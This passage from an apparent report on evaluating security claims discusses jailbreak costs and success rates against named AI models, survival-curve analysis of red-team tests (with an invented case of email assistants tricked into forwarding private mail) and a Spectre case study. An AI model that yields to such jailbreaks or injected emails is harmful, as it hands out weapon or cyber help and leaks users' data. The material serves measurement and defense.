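The automatic judge could also have missed some successes. In a human-labeled sample, it missed a third of the true jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge must miss fewer successes for some attacks, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the clean results in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weak evidence of good protection.

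This problem probably doesn't explain the clean results for Claude and GPT. People also labeled 200 replies from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks after a second review. FAR.AI argues that the judge's errors were similar enough across models to leave the ranking unchanged.

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the cost of getting them. Nobody checked whether the models' harmful answers were accurate. The models only answered messages, so the results don't cover assistants that can send email or run programs.

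### How things stood in late 2026

Later tests put the same models in a similar order. In August, an index from the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. The 59% figure is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI gives it as a measure of the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the public service, where developers usually add filters.

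Newer versions are not always stronger. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found these two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and changed which high-risk requests they refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. A cost measured on one version may be too high or too low for the next.

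Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's public contest that month, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers broke both models, but at those rates they would need about 333 attempts on average for each success against GPT-6.1 Terra and about nine against Nemotron.

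These rates measure single breaks, not the cost of a universal jailbreak, so they can't show whether $14,000 would now buy one. They show that the best-defended models are still sometimes broken and that the differences between models remain large.

### When the test stops before the defense breaks

If testers spend $14,000 on a system without breaking it, they know only that breaking it costs more than that. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and use a *survival curve* to handle it. For defenses, the curve shows the estimated share of systems still unbroken after an attacker has spent a given amount.

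Here is an invented test of four email assistants. A break means finding an email that reliably makes the assistant forward a private message.

| Assistant | Amount spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Broke |
| B | $1,000 | Still unbroken when testing stopped |
| C | $4,000 | Broke |
| D | $14,000 | Still unbroken when testing stopped |

Averaging the amounts for the two assistants that broke gives $2,050, which ignores the strongest assistant. Averaging all four amounts gives $4,775, but this treats B and D as if they had broken when the testers gave up. If the testers had spent another $14,000 on D and again found nothing, that average would have risen to $8,275, so it depends on the testers' budget as well as on the defenses.

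The usual way to draw the curve is the Kaplan–Meier method. It starts at 100% and drops only when a system breaks. At each break, the tester multiplies the current figure by the share of the systems still under test that survived it:

- At $100, four assistants are under test and one breaks. The curve drops to 3/4, or 75%.
- At $1,000, testing of B stops. The curve stays at 75%, but B no longer counts as under test.
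- At $4,000, only C and D are under test and C breaks. The curve drops to 75% × 1/2, or 37.5%.
- From there to $14,000, nothing breaks and the curve stays flat. Beyond $14,000 there are no data, so the curve ends.

B counts as a survivor up to $1,000 and then drops out, so the method uses what the testers learned about it without guessing when it would have broken. The median cost, where the curve first falls to half or below, is $4,000. A true average can't be calculated because nobody knows what breaking D would cost. But the area under the curve, $6,775, gives the average amount an attacker would spend per assistant if they stopped at the first break or at $14,000, whichever came first.

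Four systems are far too few for a precise answer. A standard 95% interval for the share unbroken after $4,000 runs from about 1% to 81%. Testers could measure what one defense adds by having many separate teams attack the same assistant with and without that defense, then comparing the two curves.

The method also assumes that testers don't stop because of how strong or weak a system seems. If they gave up on B because it seemed unusually hard to break, the curve will make assistants like these look weaker than they are. If they stopped because B seemed about to break and its developer wanted to repair it first, the curve will make these assistants look stronger than they are. The simplest safeguard is to set the same budget for every system before testing begins.

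FAR.AI tested four models in five domains, and eight of the 20 combinations broke. The eight estimated costs average about $276, but that average leaves out the twelve combinations that did not break. A survival curve would include them, falling to 60% by $581 and then staying flat. To draw one properly, a tester would need the amount actually spent on each unbroken combination, because the $14,200 is a calculated limit.

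### How much cost is enough

A survival curve doesn't show which point on it matters. In the invented example, an attacker with $50 breaks none of the assistants, one with $1,000 breaks about a quarter, and one with $10,000 breaks more than half. Anyone who claims that a defense works therefore has to say which attackers it works against.

For criminals who want money, a rough test of a defense is whether breaking it is profitable. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,000 and each use earns $500, the attacker has to use it 28 times to break even. If the developer usually blocks a new jailbreak after ten uses, the attack loses money, even though every jailbreak works at first. If the defense cost only $58 to break, a single use would be profitable.

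Cost does little to deter an attacker who isn't looking for profit. A terrorist group or a government might readily pay $14,000 for real help with a weapon, so a defense against them would have to cost far more to break, or require skills they can't hire. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its experts took, which may matter more for a lone attacker than the price. It also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse even if they can't prevent it, giving governments and others time to prepare.

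When attackers can choose their target, the weakest system matters more than the average one. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try several chatbots and use whichever one helps. In July 2026, that person only had to pay to break Grok 4.5, however hard the other models were to break. Someone who wants to rob a particular company with a malicious email has less choice, because the company chose the assistant. For that company, the relevant cost is that of breaking its own assistant.

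What the attacker gets also matters, because a low price is less alarming if the jailbreak produces only rude jokes. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

### Old prices go out of date

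Finding an attack can take much more effort than using it. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI publication, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Whoever wrote it may have spent weeks on it, but the next person only had to copy it. Once an attack is public, the effort needed to find it no longer protects users, and they remain exposed until the developer blocks it.

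Automated attacks can now do some of the searching that once took experts hours, so older estimates based on expert time may overstate what an attack costs today. AISI's seven hours would cost $1,400 at $200 an hour. If a program could do the same search for $100, breaking the same defense would cost one-fourteenth as much.

Testers can keep their figures useful for longer by publishing the number of attempts, the working hours, the tools, the model version and the date, so that others can recalculate the cost. They should do the same for systems that didn't break. If the testers of assistant D made 14,000 failed attempts at $1 each and the price later falls to 25 cents, their result then shows only that D withstood $3,500 worth of attacks.

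## Checking a published claim from start to finish: the Spectre processor attacks

Spectre is a family of attacks, made public in January 2018, that exploit the shortcuts processors take to save time. A year later, Google engineers who had tried to protect the Chrome browser from these attacks published *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019). The paper makes a universal claim: when a program runs untrusted code in the same process as a secret, there are "no known comprehensive software mitigations". Enough time has passed to check the claim against what happened next.

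### How a wrong guess leaks a secret

A processor often reaches a decision before the data it needs has arrived from memory. It guesses the outcome from past outcomes and keeps working instead of waiting. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program behaves as if the wrong steps had never happened.

Some traces remain, however. Suppose a web page asks for item 5,000 in a list of 100 items. The browser checks the number and rejects the request. But if all the earlier requests were valid, the processor may guess before the check finishes that this one is too, and briefly read whatever lies at that place in memory, such as part of a password. The steps that follow can leave a trace of the value in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data. Cached data arrives faster, so a program can work out the value by timing its own reads. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed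 that a program in JavaScript, the language of web pages, could read the memory of the browser process running it.

A *process* is a running program with its own area of memory, which the processor and operating system keep separate from other programs' memory. In early 2018, browsers often ran pages from several websites in one process and relied on checks like the one above to keep those pages separate.

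Mcilroy and colleagues describe several kinds of wrong guess, of which three matter most here:

- In a *skipped check*, the processor wrongly guesses that a request will pass, as in the example.
- In a *misdirected jump*, it guesses the wrong place to continue, and may land in code that the program would never have run at that point.
- In a *stale read*, it guesses that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write, and so picks up an old value.

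### Filling in the five parts

| Part | The Spectre claim | Stated in the 2019 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack class | Programs that read their own process's memory through traces of wrong guesses | Yes |
| Threat model and budget | The attacker supplies code, in JavaScript for example, and has a clock, however coarse. The code can run for an hour. | Yes, except for the hour, which is an example |
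| Defense set | Changes to compilers, language software and clocks, on processors of the time, with the secret still in the same process | Yes |
| Utility floor | Programs take at most 20% longer to run | No, the figure is an example |
| Failure | The attacker can read any chosen location in the process | Yes |

The missing utility floor matters most, since a browser that ran no JavaScript would be safe from JavaScript attacks. The words "no known" also limit the claim to what engineers knew in February 2019, though many readers would take it to mean that software *cannot* solve the problem. The paper offers three kinds of evidence, and they don't all support this stronger reading.

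### The formal argument

One of browser makers' first responses to Spectre was to make JavaScript's clocks less precise. In an example from Mcilroy and colleagues, data takes 3 processor cycles to arrive from the fastest cache and 12 from the next one. At three billion cycles a second, the difference is 3 nanoseconds, far too short to measure with a clock accurate only to 1,000 nanoseconds.

Their *amplification lemma* shows that an attacker can get around this by repeating the measurement until the small differences add up. If δ is the time difference and *B* is the clock's largest error, the number of repeats needed is about

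*n* = *B* / δ

or 334 in this example. Making the clock a thousand times coarser raises the number to about 333,000, which slows the attack without stopping it.

The lemma assumes that the attacker can repeat the shortcut as often as necessary. Mcilroy and colleagues argue less formally that this holds for nearly every shortcut, because one that stopped working after a while would barely speed up a long program. They also consider a clock that hides the time saved. To stay accurate, such a clock would have to make programs wait for as long as they had saved, so the shortcut would no longer speed them up.

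This argument applies even to coarse clocks that nobody has built yet, but not to a defense that prevents the secret from leaving a trace. The paper sketches a proof that one such defense, implemented in software, works against skipped checks. The compiler adds a number to the program that equals 1 while the processor is on the right path and 0 after a skipped check, and multiplies the address of every read by that number. After a wrong guess, the processor can read only address 0, which holds no secret.

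That proof applies to a simplified processor that guesses only which way a branch will go. Real processors guess in several ways at once, and *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) analyzes leaks that can arise when these kinds of guessing interact. A defense can also disappear from the finished program, as happened when an engineer on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, added an optimization that accidentally removed the team's Spectre protections.

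### The demonstrations

McIlroy and colleagues built working attacks. A C++ program exploited skipped checks to read over 1,000 bytes a second with 99.99% accuracy, and a JavaScript one read over 10 bytes a second with a coarse clock. An attack using stale reads could leak 2,500 bytes a second, but it worked only 0.01% of the time at first and up to 20% after improvements.

At 10 bytes a second, an attacker needs about three seconds to read a 32-byte key but about 116 days to read 100 megabytes. An attacker with an hour therefore has to work out roughly where the secret is.

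The demonstrations prove that real machines leak, but they are weaker evidence that the defenses fail, because the paper gives leak rates with a defense switched on only for the coarse clock. For stale reads, it reports only that these attacks defeat "everything we could think of". The engineers who wrote this wanted a defense to work and had spent months looking for one, so their report is more credible than the same words from a rival. But outsiders can't tell from it how hard they tried each idea.

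### The price of each defense

The team also measured how much several defenses slowed V8, mostly with a JavaScript speed test called Octane.

| Defense | Aimed at | Effect on running time | Why it is not a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser clocks | Reading the traces | Not measured | Attackers can repeat the measurement |
| A barrier to guessing at every branch | Skipped checks | 2.8 times as long | Cost |
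| Retpolines, which replace the jumps that processors misdirect | Misdirected jumps | 1.52 times as long | Cost, and they don't work on all processors |
| Forcing list positions into range | Skipped checks on lists | 10% longer | It covers only lists |
| Multiplying addresses by 1 or 0 | Skipped checks | 19% longer | It covers only skipped checks |
| Clearing unused memory | Some stale reads | 1% to 4% longer | Other stale reads remain |

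Only the first row supports "cannot work". Barriers and retpolines support "costs too much", but only for someone who sets the minimum for "too much" near a 20% slowdown. A bank running a small program on valuable data might accept it taking 2.8 times as long. The last three defenses each cause an acceptable slowdown, but they leave gaps, and combining them with other defenses slows programs further. If slowdowns multiply, the address defense and retpolines together would make the speed test take about 81% longer and still not stop stale reads.

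The strong claim therefore depends on stale reads. Mcilroy and colleagues considered putting a barrier before every read, but thought it would slow programs by orders of magnitude. They reported no measurement of this, and the slowdown they measured for barriers at branches was much smaller. A solution that slowed programs less would have meant redesigning part of the compiler, auditing all the software that supports it, and inventing new protections for the browser's C++ code. They estimated that the compiler work alone might take years, with no guarantee of success.

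V8's *A year with Spectre* (2019) calls software protection against every possible leak "infeasible", and the first reason it gives is that the work was out of proportion to the threat. That is a good reason for a company to stop looking, but it doesn't prove that no solution exists. The evidence strongly supports the claim that no complete software defense is known. It also supports the claim that defenses based on clocks cannot work, but it leaves open whether some other software defense could.

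### Moving the secrets elsewhere

*Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018), from Chromium, the project that develops Chrome's underlying code, told Chrome's developers to start assuming that a web page can read everything in its own process. The remedy, Site Isolation, gives each website a separate process. The processor's wrong guesses still leave traces, but Site Isolation aims to keep data worth stealing out of the attacker's process (Google, 2018).

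Site Isolation is outside the defense set because it puts the secret and the attacker's code in separate processes. Yet it is largely software. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes almost 450,000 lines of code, which rely on the processor and operating system to keep processes apart. Anyone who shortened the claim to "software can't stop Spectre" could easily have ruled out the defense that Chrome adopted.

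Reis and colleagues compared large groups of desktop users with and without Site Isolation. It raised Chrome's total memory use by 9% to 13% and increased the time before a page showed its first content by at most 2.25%. The median number of processes showing web pages rose from 4.4 to 6.2. With Site Isolation, Chrome could restore precise clocks and remove its compiler defenses, which V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* says could slow heavy computation by as much as 15%.

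The protection has gaps. Two addresses within the same website, such as a shop's main page and its help pages, can still share a process, and a page can still load images and scripts from other sites into its own process. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome on Android phones isolates only the sites that users log in to. Reis and colleagues excluded attacks between processes, which they left to the makers of processors and operating systems.

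Other browser makers followed. When Mozilla began introducing its own version in Firefox, The Hacker News (2021) quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that process separation was "the only way" to provide the protection needed. This universal claim has held up less well than the one from 2019.

### What later attacks did to the claim

Cloudflare, which runs other companies' code on its servers, kept thousands of customers in one process. Separate processes would have taken too long to start, and the server would have lost time switching between them. A defense that is practical for a browser with six sites open may leave a server below its utility floor.

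Cloudflare relied mainly on software instead. It froze the clock while a customer's code ran and banned parallel threads and shared memory, which can serve as substitute clocks. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) showed that a Spectre attack still worked, and proposed a detector that moves suspicious code into its own process. The attack leaked only 120 bits an hour, so the detector seemed to have plenty of time to catch it.

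*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included Cloudflare employees defeated these protections on the company's live service. The team got the time over a network connection and amplified small timing differences, much as the lemma predicts. The detector acted only after a program had finished, so they kept theirs running. They leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16% accuracy. At that speed, stealing a 300-byte login token would take about three minutes instead of 20 hours.

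The team attacked only its own test programs, at night, when the servers were quiet. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. Still, this was an adaptive attack on defenses in actual use, a kind of evidence the 2019 paper mostly lacked.

Cloudflare then added *memory protection keys*, a processor feature that blocks a program from reading memory tagged with a different key. About 12 keys are available, so assigning them at random would block 11 in 12 reads of another customer's memory, or 92%. Cloudflare improves on this by giving different keys to customers whose data lies close together and using V8's sandbox to limit how far a read can reach.

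The customers still share a process, so this is evidence against Mozilla's "only way" claim. It doesn't refute the 2019 claim, because the keys are hardware. The sandbox is software, and it stopped the team's attack in a local test. Schwarzl and colleagues warn that other Spectre attacks might get around the sandbox but did not demonstrate one, so the strong claim is neither proved nor refuted.

The problem persists in new processors. Schwarzl and colleagues cite two attacks from 2025 that read sensitive data from the browsers Safari and Chrome on Apple chips, which predict which data a program will need next or what its value will be. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that some processors with a newer, open design are vulnerable to all the major variants, and that software defenses written for other processors don't transfer directly. VUSec's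 *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes an attack in which old predictions remain after the code they were made for is gone. The researchers used it to build two working attacks on the core of the Linux operating system.

### What later attacks did to process isolation

Spectre attacks have also leaked data between processes. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes a barrier on some Intel processors that is meant to erase old guesses so that one program can't influence the next. A fault in the processor's built-in code let some guesses survive, and Wikner built a working attack between processes. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports leaks between programs with different privileges even with every Spectre defense switched on. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reported in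 August 2026 that two MIT researchers had got past protections from Intel and AMD and read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix.

None of this is evidence for the 2019 claim, which covered only attacks within one process. It does show that the claim "process isolation works" must state its own threat model and date, but it is weak evidence that no boundary can hold. *SpecIBT* (2026) notes that attacks on Spectre defenses often exploit implementation mistakes, unclear attacker models or overly optimistic assumptions, all of which developers can correct. Until they do, keeping each site in its own browser process still leaves much less data for a malicious page to steal.

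### A checklist for any universal claim

| Question | Answer for Spectre |
|---|---|
| Which attacks does the claim cover? | Those that read memory within one process. Attacks between processes don't count. |
| What can the attacker know, reach and spend? | The attacker runs code beside the secret and has some kind of clock. The paper sets no budget. |
| Which defenses does it cover? | Software changes on the processors of 2019. Separate processes and new hardware are outside the set. |
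| How useful must the system remain? | The paper doesn't say. With a limit of 20% extra running time, barriers are too slow. |
| What result would refute the claim? | A software defense that stops every kind of wrong guess from leaking secrets, at an acceptable speed. |
| Did anyone attack each defense with an attack designed for it? | Yes for Cloudflare's defenses in 2026. The 2019 paper gives no leak rates for most defenses. |
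| Do the defeated defenses still help? | Yes. Coarser clocks slow attackers down. |
| How much does a successful attack cost? | About three seconds for a 32-byte key in the 2019 JavaScript test, once the attacker knows where it is. |
| What extends the result to untested defenses? | A lemma and an informal argument for clocks, and engineers' judgment for stale reads. |
| Do the theorem's conditions hold in practice? | Yes for clocks. Attackers found one over the network after Cloudflare froze its own. |
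| Does the evidence show "cannot work" or "costs too much"? | Coarser clocks cannot work. Barriers cost too much. For stale reads, nobody knew of an affordable solution. |
| Does a defense outside the set work? | Separate processes do much of the job, for 9% to 13% more memory, but they need repairs as new flaws appear. |
| Is the evidence still current? | Attacks in 2026 confirmed the warning about clocks. The V8 sandbox, a newer software defense, needs more testing. |
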